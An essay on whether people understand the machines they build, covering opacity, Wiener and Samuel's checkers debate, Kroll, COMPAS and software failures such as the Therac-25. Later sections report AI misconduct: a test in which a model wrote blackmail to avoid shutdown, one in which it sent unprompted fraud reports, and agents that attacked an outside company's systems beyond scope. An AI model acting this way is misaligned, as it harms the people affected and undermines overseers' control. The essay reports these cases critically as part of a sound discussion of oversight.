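# Whether people can understand the decisions of the complex machines they build, and how much they must understand before handing over control

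## What does it mean to understand a machine's decision?

Delegation here means letting a system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make. Lenders delegate when they use software to score applicants, and so do hospitals when they let a program estimate a patient's risk of disease. Many of the systems people now use this way are opaque, meaning that a particular person, for a particular purpose, does not or cannot know how they work. Philosophers of science took up opacity in the 2000s because of computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to check. The same worry has since spread to machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from examples and no programmer writes it.

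Whether a person may hand over a decision that matters seems to depend partly on how well they understand the system that will make it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a case that shows why. Security staff use a trained system to flag threats, and it flags an unarmed person. If a person decides what happens next, the mistake does little harm, because they look at the footage, see no weapon and drop the matter. The same system could instead be part of a weapon that selects and engages its own targets. The staff don't know what triggers the system, so they can't foresee the mistake or keep the weapon away from places where it would occur. If the weapon is out of range of its operators, nobody can intervene. Someone would also have to answer for the resulting death, even though nobody foresaw it.

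(Wood and Rebera would object to the word "decision" here. Machines, they hold, execute processes and do not decide anything. The practical question survives the objection, since a person would otherwise have had to settle the matter.)

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that people who decide whether to release an advanced AI system need enough understanding to decide well and to answer for the result. The paper asserts this more than it argues for it, and an obvious objection is that people take aspirin without knowing any chemistry. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "understanding" means, and the word covers at least four different things.

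### One loan rule, understood four ways

Suppose a lender scores every applicant like this:

score = 2 × income band − 3 × missed payments + years at address

Anyone who scores 5 or more gets a loan. An applicant in income band 4, with one missed payment and one year at her address, scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and gets the loan. With a second missed payment, she would have scored 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender would have refused her.

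*Understanding the design* means knowing what a system is for, how it came to be and why its makers built it that way. In this case, the lender might want its money back, and an analyst might have studied old accounts and given missed payments the heaviest weight because they correlated most strongly with default. The formula contains none of this, so a stranger could apply it perfectly without knowing why it uses a 3 rather than a 2.

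*Understanding the mechanism* means knowing the internal steps that turn an input into an output, in terms a person can follow. The rule has two multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with 5. It already uses terms a person can follow, such as "missed payments", but that requirement matters a great deal when the numbers have no names.

*Understanding the behaviour* means being able to predict what a system will do across the situations it will meet. For a rule this small, knowing the mechanism is nearly enough. But a person could know the formula by heart and still not notice that it sets no limit on the credit for years spent in the same house. An applicant in band 1 with five missed payments and twenty years in the same house scores 2 − 15 + 20 = 7 and gets the loan, which is almost certainly not what the lender wanted.

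*Understanding a single decision* means knowing which facts produced one output and what would have changed it. The woman who scored 6 would have lost her loan if she had missed one more payment or if her income had been one band lower. Her year at the address made no difference to the decision, since she would have scored 5 without it. If she had missed two payments, her score would have been 3, and either a higher income band or two more years at the address would have got her the loan. A clerk can tell her all this without showing her the formula.

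So a person can have one of the four kinds of understanding without another, even when the whole machine is a one-line formula. A clerk who has seen ten thousand applications decided may predict the next decision very well and know nothing about the weights.

### What changes when a trained network replaces the rule

Now the lender replaces the rule with a neural network trained on its old accounts. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons, though they only loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

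The simplest network is the perceptron, which dates from 1958. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) describes the original as returning one if a weighted sum of its inputs is over a threshold, and zero otherwise. This is almost the same as the loan rule, with weights of 2, −3 and 1 and a threshold of 5, except that the original perceptron took only zeros and ones as inputs. Modern neurons usually apply a nonlinear function to the sum before passing it on, for instance by sending zero whenever it is negative. This lets a stack of layers pick up patterns that no single weighted sum could express, because without the nonlinear function the layers would collapse into one such sum.

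The other change is that training sets the weights, rather than a person. A single neuron shows how. Suppose it starts with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0 for income band, missed payments and years at address, and the target is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who didn't. The first old account is a borrower in band 4 with two missed payments and one year at the address, who defaulted. The neuron gives 2 and the target is 0, so the error is 2. The training procedure then subtracts from each weight a small step (say 0.01) times the error times that weight's input. It subtracts 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, which leaves 0.42, −0.04 and −0.02. The same borrower now scores 1.58.

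The error is now slightly smaller, and missed payments have a negative weight that no analyst set. The procedure then moves to the next account. Accounts that were repaid shift the weights the other way, and after many passes through the data the weights settle at values where the total error is low. In a network with many layers, the procedure works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly at once.

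The lender's engineers can inspect every one of these numbers before, during and after training, so their difficulty in understanding the machine's decisions doesn't come from a lack of access. Creel points out that someone who knows the input and the current weights could trace each neuron's response through the layers and predict the final classification, at least for smaller networks.

A machine's decision can be hard to understand partly because the calculation is long. Zachary Lipton, whose test Creel discusses, calls a model simulatable if a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this for the loan rule in a few seconds. A network with a billion parameters, which is small for a current language model, needs roughly a billion multiplications for a single pass, so a person doing one a second without sleep would take about thirty-two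 years. Someone who finished would have confirmed that the answer follows from the numbers, but still could not say why these numbers classify borrowers correctly or how much any one neuron contributed.

The change reduces the four kinds of understanding by different amounts. The engineers still understand much of the design, because they know the goal, the data and the training procedure. But if asked why one parameter is 0.0137, they can only say that nudging it there lowered the error. They lose the most understanding of the mechanism. The numbers in the middle layers have no names, and a neuron may respond to a blend of income and postcode that nobody has a word for. Networks also represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. As for behaviour, there is no longer a short formula in which a careful reader might spot the twenty-year resident, so the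 engineers have to look for him by trying cases.

Engineers can investigate a single decision by changing one fact about the applicant, such as adding a second missed payment, and running the machine again to see whether the outcome changes. This works well when the machine uses only three facts. If it uses three thousand, changing them one at a time misses every effect that depends on two facts together, and there are about four and a half million pairs to test.

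Creel describes a working group of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider that considered using deep learning, meaning networks of many layers, to sort particle collisions. The sorting keeps only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. The networks were faster, but they gave no way to reconstruct why they kept some collisions and discarded the rest. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare", a reasonable worry if the discarded collisions might include the discovery they hope for. Research into the inner workings of networks has advanced since then, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the available explanations as partial, and as covering processes simpler than the high-level abilities that make these models interesting.

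### What opacity is

In a 2016 paper that Creel draws on, as do Wood and Rebera, Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of algorithms to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when the lender keeps the formula to itself. The second is lack of skill, as when the lender publishes the formula but the applicant can't read it. The third is the scale and form of learned systems, which optimise over a huge number of dimensions in a way that doesn't match how people reason. The division is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure addresses secrecy, and schooling or a patient adviser addresses lack of skill. Neither helps much with the mismatch, which makes these systems hard for engineers to understand too.

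Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that are opaque in practice, because they have too many connections for anyone to go through, from systems that are opaque in principle, meaning that no user or developer is in a position to understand them. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are both. The distinction is less clear than they suggest, because one of their reasons for opacity in principle is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, and research could supply it.

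Most philosophers start from the definition Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know at that time all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for knowing whether and why the result holds. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative to a person. The loan rule is opaque to the applicant until the lender shows her the formula, and then becomes transparent to her even though the rule has not changed. Humphreys was writing about simulations, and argued that no human can examine and justify every step of the computations behind one.

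The definition depends on which elements of a computation count as relevant, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this creates a dilemma. If the computation is divided into large steps, such as "solve the equations for this moment", there are few enough for a scientist to know something about each, so the process isn't opaque. Nobody can know every step if it is divided into single additions, but then it is doubtful that each addition is relevant to anything. Other philosophers have tried to repair the definition by calling a computation opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. His version suits trained networks better, because someone who spent thirty-two years checking a network's arithmetic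 by hand would still find the network about as opaque as before.

Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, since programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and particular data. In her example of the third kind, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment of telescopes carried by balloons and corrupt the data, a fault nobody would find by reading the program. The data can also be skewed from the start. If police arrest one group more often than another for the same offences, a score built on past arrests inherits that skew, even though nothing in the formula shows it.

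Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. On her account, machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. Engineers know the training algorithm well because somebody wrote it, but they lack functional transparency for the learned one. When people disagree about whether anyone knows how these systems work, they are often talking about different algorithms.

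To define understanding, Barrett and colleagues draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who wrote *True Enough* (2017). To a first approximation, she defines it as a commitment to a comprehensive and systematically linked body of information that rests on fact and responds to reasons and evidence. That information must also let a person draw nontrivial inferences, argue and perhaps act. A printout of a network's billion parameters rests on fact, but no reader can see how the parameters fit together or use them to predict what the network will do with the next applicant without carrying out the full calculation.

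Elgin also allows understanding to include things that aren't true. She calls them felicitous falsehoods, which Colombo's review of *True Enough* describes as inaccurate representations that do their job despite being inaccurate. "People who keep missing payments don't get loans" is false of the lender's rule, as the man with twenty years in one house shows. It is true enough for a borrower deciding whether to pay a bill on time, but useless to an auditor looking for that man. A simplified account of a network may therefore count as understanding for one purpose and not for another. By Colombo's account, though, Elgin is concerned with grasping a whole topic rather than individual events, so her definition fits the mechanism and behaviour of a system better than it fits a single decision.

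Barrett and colleagues make the definition testable by proposing that a person who understands should be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They have drafted tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them out to see whether they measure what a decision-maker understands.

### Who has to understand

Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers sometimes use "opacity" for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who face it. Anyone using the second sense has to specify which people, and at least four kinds of people have a stake in the lender's network.

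The person affected mostly needs to understand a single decision. A refused applicant wants to know what counted against her, whether it was correct, and what she could do about it. The model's weights would not help her, and some laws give her a claim to an explanation. The operator, here a loan officer who uses the system every day, needs above all to understand how it behaves, so that he knows for which applicants its output is reliable and for which he should make further enquiries. Creel reports that doctors often decline to use diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even where it has been shown to reduce error. That may be a mistake, but it is an understandable one for a doctor who can't tell the good outputs from the bad ones.

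The overseer, who is charged with checking, correcting or stopping the system, has the hardest position of the four. She must recognise when an output is wrong, which takes some understanding of the system's behaviour and of the case in front of her, and she must do so in time to act. Appointing a human overseer doesn't guarantee either. Wood and Rebera mention high-frequency trading, where no person is fast enough to intervene, and the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output even when they could intervene.

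That leaves the maker, who has both the skill and full access to the system. She needs to understand the mechanism because the system will eventually fail and somebody will ask her to fix it. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) argues that what training produces in language models is still something of a mystery to the engineers, and that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand.

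## Do designers understand a machine because they made it?

Many people would assume that designers understand a machine because they made it, and the idea behind this has a long history. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people can fully know only what they have made themselves. He thought people can be certain about geometry because they invented its points and lines, but only God fully understands nature, because God made it. Vico later extended the principle to laws and institutions, which people also made and could therefore hope to understand.

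Vico's claim that makers understand what they make assumes that they compose it from elements they already understand. Machines seem to fit, since somebody chose each part and can usually say why, but people make many things without that understanding. Bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. They knew the recipe and could predict how the loaf would turn out, but they did not know what was happening in the dough.

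The best-known version of the claim for computers comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This is a limit on what the machine can do. To conclude that its users understand it, we would have to assume that anyone who orders every step knows what the steps will produce.

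Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that making a machine does not guarantee understanding it. He wrote that machines often surprised him, and he attributed the view that they cannot to the assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Turing also proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, roughly as people teach a child. He thought the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, programmers try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Learning machines barely existed when Turing wrote, but by the end of the decade one could play checkers, and two people who knew a good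 deal about it drew opposite conclusions.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program and reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in only eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better than its programmer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought this ought to worry people and explained why in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960).

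Wiener argued that once a learning machine improves its own policy, its designers and operators lose "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions, and of what many of its operations are for. They are then badly placed to foresee a harmful side effect in time to prevent it. He therefore rejected the saying that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People often took this to mean that makers can always step in and change what a machine is doing.

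Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build, but his main concern was how long this would take. Understanding a machine might take them longer than the machine takes to act, perhaps by years or generations, and criticism is useless once the damage is done. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He concluded that people's understanding has to develop as fast as the machine's performance.

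An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to press it. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. He also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. The example is slightly odd, since it's easy to understand how a factory makes bottles. The owner went bankrupt because he set a goal he didn't quite want and wasn't watching the stock.

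Wiener had the same worry about war. Nobody could train a machine on enough real push-button wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules in a way that destroyed the country. In that case the designers would have misunderstood their own design, which Vico would expect them to know best.

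Samuel answered in *Science* that September and defended the saying that Wiener had attacked. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and it can't do anything until someone has told it how. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

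Wiener had partly invited this reply by warning that machines were getting closer to dominating people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted. But his main argument requires only that the designer can't follow what the machine is doing, whether or not the machine has a will. Arthur Samuel's reply misses this because "put in" can mean either supplying what determines a result or knowing the result. Someone who types two twenty-digit numbers into a calculator has put in everything that determines their product, but still doesn't know the product.

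### What Samuel knew about his own program

To choose a move, Samuel's program looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming each side would pick its best move. The score was a weighted sum, much like the lender's loan rule. Samuel listed the properties to measure, such as mobility, which is roughly the number of squares a player's pieces could move to. The program had to find the weights itself, because their correct signs and relative sizes were, in Samuel's words, "unknown and unspecified".

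Samuel's program found its coefficients partly by playing itself. One copy adjusted its coefficients after each move, while the other kept the same ones for the whole game. If the learning copy won, its opponent was given the new coefficients.

A small change in the weights can change the program's move. Wiener returned to the program a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he imagined the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces changing from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose move A leads to a position that measures 3, 6 and 5 on these properties, and move B leads to one that measures 4, 4 and 4. With the old weights, A scores 71 and B scores 68, so the program plays A. With the new weights, A scores 58 and B scores 60, so it plays B.

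Anyone could read such weights and check this choice with a pencil in a minute, but real games took far more work. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that by 1967 the program used some twenty-seven properties and could evaluate 66,000 positions in about five minutes. A person who spent one minute on each position would need about forty-six days without sleep to work out the program's next move. Samuel understood his program's mechanism about as well as anyone could, but this did not help him predict its moves during a game.

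Wiener conceded that in one sense Samuel had built all of his checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. Those losses are better evidence that Samuel couldn't foresee particular moves than that he couldn't foresee the program's habits, because a person can know exactly how a calculator works and still lose to it at long division. Wiener also mentioned that Samuel was no checkers expert and learned to beat the program after a little more instruction and practice, so he may have lacked skill at checkers more than insight into his program.

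*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports Samuel's view that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that was unknowable to people. In a few seconds it did an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but Wiener had said nearly the same thing in 1960, when he accepted that people could eventually understand the machine but worried about how long they would need. The two men largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether the time people needed was a problem, which it plainly wasn't for a game of checkers.

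Samuel's own later work produced the evidence most awkward for him. In the 1960s he replaced the weighted sum with signature tables, which recorded how properties worked in combination, and he believed they had cured the program's main defects. In his draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he admitted that these hopes were never realised. Even players below master level discovered basic weaknesses and led the program into lines of play where it did very badly. They understood part of its behaviour better than Samuel did, although he had written the code and they could see only the board.

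Having built the program did help Samuel in other ways. In 1967 he could list five glaring defects of the earlier version, including the false assumption that the value of a position is a simple sum of its properties. An opponent might have exploited that defect without being able to name it. But Samuel could rarely test a change in isolation, because the program's rules of thumb affected one another, and he thought a definitive set of experiments was virtually impossible. He had to change many things at once and judge from incomplete tests whether the program was improving.

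Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained that people who followed Wiener were "flaying the computer for man's failings". His complaint was about blame. If people say a machine did something by itself, they may stop asking who decided to use it.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

The most developed modern defence of the idea that makers understand their machines, Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), is also concerned with blame. Kroll argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody builds each one for a purpose and somebody decides that it is good enough to use. Those people must have had reasons to think it would work, and Kroll counts those reasons as an understanding of what the system does. If the people affected can't find out the reasons, that is because the people in charge didn't record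 them or won't share them. Kroll therefore attributes opacity to power and doesn't accept complexity as an excuse, since aircraft are complex too and the systems used in aviation still come with robust guarantees of safety.

Kroll therefore wants outsiders to ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and how anyone knows that the finished system meets the requirements. He also wants people to measure what the system does once it is in use. In this report's terms, he wants people to understand the design and the behaviour, and he thinks critics fixate on the mechanism.

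In one of his examples, a credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and so are better risks. A reviewer should reject that model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and she can do so without knowing anything about neurons. But she does have to find out that the model uses clothing, which is easy if the data has a column labelled "clothing" and much harder if a network has learned to detect it in photographs.

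The weak point in the argument is the step from judging a system fit for its purpose to understanding it. Suppose the lender's manager judges a neural network fit and approves it because a competitor has one, though he understands nothing about it. Kroll would call this malpractice, his word for deploying inadequate technology. But the manager's fault is that he approved the network without the understanding that approval requires. Nobody could commit this fault if approving a system were a way of understanding it. So a sound judgement of fitness depends on already having some understanding of the system, and can't be the source of that understanding.

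Kroll also discusses COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll points out that this disparity follows mathematically from local arrest rates and the design requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everyone. Yet he also says that nobody had noticed the problem before ProPublica's investigation. Much as Turing would have expected, the designers had missed one of the most important consequences of their own requirement.

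Kroll could fairly reply that somebody should have examined the score more closely, and that the audit proves such examination works. But the audit shows only that people can come to understand such a system, and the score was already in use before anyone did.

A lender can choose a three-term formula over a network, and it can choose whether to keep its records secret, but once it has trained a network, it can't choose for the numbers in the middle layers to have names. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, and that no audit is guaranteed to recover them. But he thinks people often don't need to understand the mechanism. Nobody understands the inner workings of human decision-makers either, and he expects careful validation to provide most of what people want from explanations.

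A fairer reading of his thesis is that whoever deploys a system is responsible for having had good enough reasons to do so, and can't excuse themselves by calling it a black box. This rule holds even if nobody can understand how the system works. It would be demanding, because an organisation that couldn't find good enough reasons would have to leave the system switched off.

### The "black box myth"

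More recent writers have made the claim about language models. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses AI companies of cultivating a mystery that benefits them. His main example is Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down. The emails also implied that the engineer was cheating on his spouse. In 84% of the runs, the model's text described blackmail, and journalists reported the result as a dramatic reminder that such models are black boxes.

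Salvaggio thinks there is much less to explain. A language model associates words in a vast mathematical space and produces text consistent with its prompt, and the testers had written a prompt that set up a blackmail story. He says we still can't see how training produced particular correlations from so much data.

Salvaggio explains a second test in the same way. Anthropic's researchers told Claude to "act boldly" in service of values such as integrity and gave it information about a trial of a fictional drug, and it wrote emails reporting fraud. He says the model again generated text that suited the text it was given. This is a useful corrective to talk about the model's conscience, but it explains too much. It would have fitted just as well if only 10% of the runs in the first test had described blackmail, because a story about a loyal assistant who accepts being shut down also suits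 that prompt. Anyone deciding whether to connect such a model to a company's email needs to know which story it will produce and how often, and they can't work that out from the general principle.

Salvaggio is more convincing about secrecy. Companies choose the training data, the standards for assessing it, and the system prompt, the hidden instructions sent to a model along with a user's message. They could publish all of this without any advance in research. When a company says that nobody understands its model, people may forget how much the company does understand and keeps to itself. The company would then be blaming the model's scale for opacity that Burrell would attribute to secrecy.

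Arlie Coles, a researcher in speech and language AI, defends the developers' knowledge more directly. "We do know what we're building and how it works," she wrote in an essay quoted in Mind Matters' *Do AI Developers Really Not Know What They’re Making?*. She describes neural networks as number-mappers that depend on human programmers, and thinks anyone can grasp the big intuitions behind them. She is probably right about that, but those intuitions are the same for a network that scores borrowers and one that writes sonnets. A lender can't use them to explain why one network approves an applicant whom another, built and trained in the same way, refuses.

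The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the boldest version of this claim in 2023, when it told legislators that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Salvaggio and Coles think only that people exaggerate the problem or misdescribe it. The firm's claim is also hard to reconcile with Salvaggio's essay. Although he doesn't want to make models seem mysterious, he wrote two years later that they are impenetrable clusters of numerical values that engineers can't edit with any precision. The firm had also invested in AI companies, so it stood to gain if legislators stopped worrying about the problem.

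### What developers say about their own models

Leading developers have repeatedly contradicted the investors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2025 essay that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He said they were right to be concerned, and called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That is doubtful, since aspirin was sold for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But Salvaggio, who quotes the essay, agrees with Amodei's main point as it applies to the connections inside a network.

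In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected more statements of this sort in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. The statements are about different things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that no one fully understands the consequences of AI becoming so capable. He could have said that even if he understood every part of the machine, as early car makers could have about cars.

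Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that it was starting to get "really hard" to audit models' behaviour for alignment, meaning how well they stick to the goals people intended. He added that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones that look inside the model, to keep up. Google DeepMind described its tools for examining a model's internal mechanism as a microscope. It hopes they will reveal cases where the reasoning a model writes down differs from its internal state.

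Alex Mallen works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that doesn't develop these models. He told VandeHei and Allen that developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than the makers of traditional software, and are "sort of growing" the model. This is close to the baker's position, since growers choose the seed and the soil and often know quite well what will come up.

Developers have motives both to exaggerate and to hide their ignorance of how their products work. Salvaggio suspects that mystery helps to sell these products, and it may. But admitting ignorance could also put off a buyer such as a bank, and Salvaggio himself remarks that a technology nobody can control is just a shoddy system unless it inspires awe. Developers' statements about their own understanding are therefore weaker evidence than what researchers can reconstruct from a model.

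An incident in July 2026 gives some support to Wiener's argument from time. During an evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators could read the agents' written reasoning after the attack was over. One agent had noted that the task was impossible, that the attack was outside the intended scope and that its peers were doing it. But there was too much evidence for the investigators to read themselves, so they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

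### Where the two sides disagree

Some of these disagreements disappear once each person specifies what they understand. Coles can be right about neural networks in general, and Amodei about the particular mechanism that training produced. Samuel was right that his program's play came from instructions he had written, which doesn't conflict with Wiener's point that nobody could follow the play fast enough to intervene. Kroll and Salvaggio both accept that the mechanism of a trained network is hard to interpret.

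They still disagree about how well makers can foresee behaviour from the design. Kroll says that even where designers can't foresee the specifics, they can review, manage and constrain them, and can consult people who see what they miss. His example is fake news on social media, which journalism scholars might have expected long before programmers did. The checkers players and the COMPAS audit support his point about outsiders, but they are also evidence against any maker who claims to know a system's behaviour because he built it. Hubinger's worry is harder for Kroll to answer, because Hubinger's job is to test models and he doubts that the present tests will keep up.

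The other disagreement is about what to do while people still don't understand the mechanism. Amodei wants researchers to work it out. Salvaggio would rather have companies disclose their data and design decisions, and thinks people can refuse to use AI where reliability is paramount. A regulator with a small budget might have to choose between hiring people to study the lender's network and making the lender hand over its data, its test results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the system. The lender could hand over the documents tomorrow, but the minutes won't include how the network treats some unusual group of applicants if nobody thought to test for it.

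## Why can programmers lose track of software they wrote line by line?

People built machines they couldn't understand long before machine learning was common. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, complained about this in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), when programmers still wrote nearly all software by hand. Teams had assembled the largest systems over many years, and he hesitated to say that anyone had designed them. By the time such a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on to other work, and no single person or small team understood its inner workings. Weizenbaum thought the possibility Wiener had described in 1960 had long since come true.

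Weizenbaum concluded that people were relying on decisions made by rules nobody knew any more, and that nobody dared to change the systems much because a change in one place might break something in another. He therefore expected such systems only to grow. His prediction was too strong, since companies do sometimes replace old software, though they often find it slow and frightening.

The lines of these programs contained readable names, which the numbers inside a trained network don't have. A programmer could have explained almost any line, but not what all the lines would do together.

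### How readable lines add up to an unreadable program

Suppose the lender's software has 60 independent on/off settings, such as whether to count overtime as income. Anyone could explain each setting in a sentence, but together they have 2^60 combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need about 36,500 years to finish. Sixty settings is also a small example, since two ordinary whole numbers in a computer's memory have more possible combinations of values.

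Testers can find many faults without trying every combination of the 60 on/off settings, because most settings don't affect one another. Ten well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings, so they will exercise any fault that depends on only two. They will probably miss a fault that requires six settings to be in particular positions, and they may miss one that depends on timing.

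Timing can cause errors even in tiny programs. Suppose a borrower's account holds £100 and two programs access it at the same time, one to add a £30 refund and the other to take a £50 payment. Each program reads the balance, calculates the new one and writes it. The account should end up with £80. But if both programs read £100 before either writes, the account ends up with £130 or £50, depending on which program writes last. The six steps can happen in 20 different orders, and only the two in which one program finishes before the other starts give £80.

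A race condition is a bug that appears only when the steps of two programs overlap in certain orders. It can survive years of testing because each program runs for a tiny fraction of a second, so the two almost never overlap. If each program has ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders.

Large programs also have many authors, who may make different assumptions about what the same number means. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave the thrusters' effect in imperial units and another team's software read the figures as metric. Either program would have worked with software that used the same units.

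Programmers can forget the reasons for their design choices even when they write a program alone. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes returning to a widely used tool he wrote to free disk space on the computers where programmers test their code. The hard part was keeping track of his reasons for the design, which had "lived only in my head". When somebody proposed a change, he often had to reconstruct those reasons before he could judge what side effects it would have. He then wrote some of them down, including why an option to delete the computer's overflow memory should be off by default. Deleting it can make a later job run out of memory, and the failure can be mistaken for almost any other problem, so a stranger reading the code would be unlikely to guess why the option was off.

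The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that writing down the reasons for a program's design could never be enough for others to understand it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he described a group that took over a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) with its full text, its documentation and advice from the people who wrote it. The new group still proposed additions that ignored features the design already had and would have ruined its structure. Naur concluded that understanding a program consists of a theory in its programmers' heads, which is lost when they disperse.

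### Accidents nobody anticipated

The sociologist Charles Perrow found a similar problem in power stations, chemical plants and ships. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described systems as complex when their parts interact in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see. He called them tightly coupled when one step quickly triggers the next, with little slack for people to stop it. He argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, without claiming that they are frequent.

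His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The valve's indicator light went out, so the operators believed the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending power to the valve. They then cut back the emergency cooling water, which would have been sensible if the valve had closed.

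Perrow also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds parts that can interact. Other researchers have objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet operate for years with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any system can look complex and tightly coupled after an accident. It explains some accidents much better than others, as three well-documented software failures show.

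### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The earlier Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that prevented the strong beam from firing without the target in place. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, which one programmer had written over several years.

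In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor back and corrected it. She had entered many prescriptions and was fast, which turned out to matter:

1. When she first reached the end of the form, the software began setting the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The routine that should have watched for corrections during those eight seconds stopped watching after it had set the first magnet.
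3. Her correction came after that but before the eight seconds were up, so this routine missed it and left the beam at X-ray strength.
4. Another routine, running at the same time, did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

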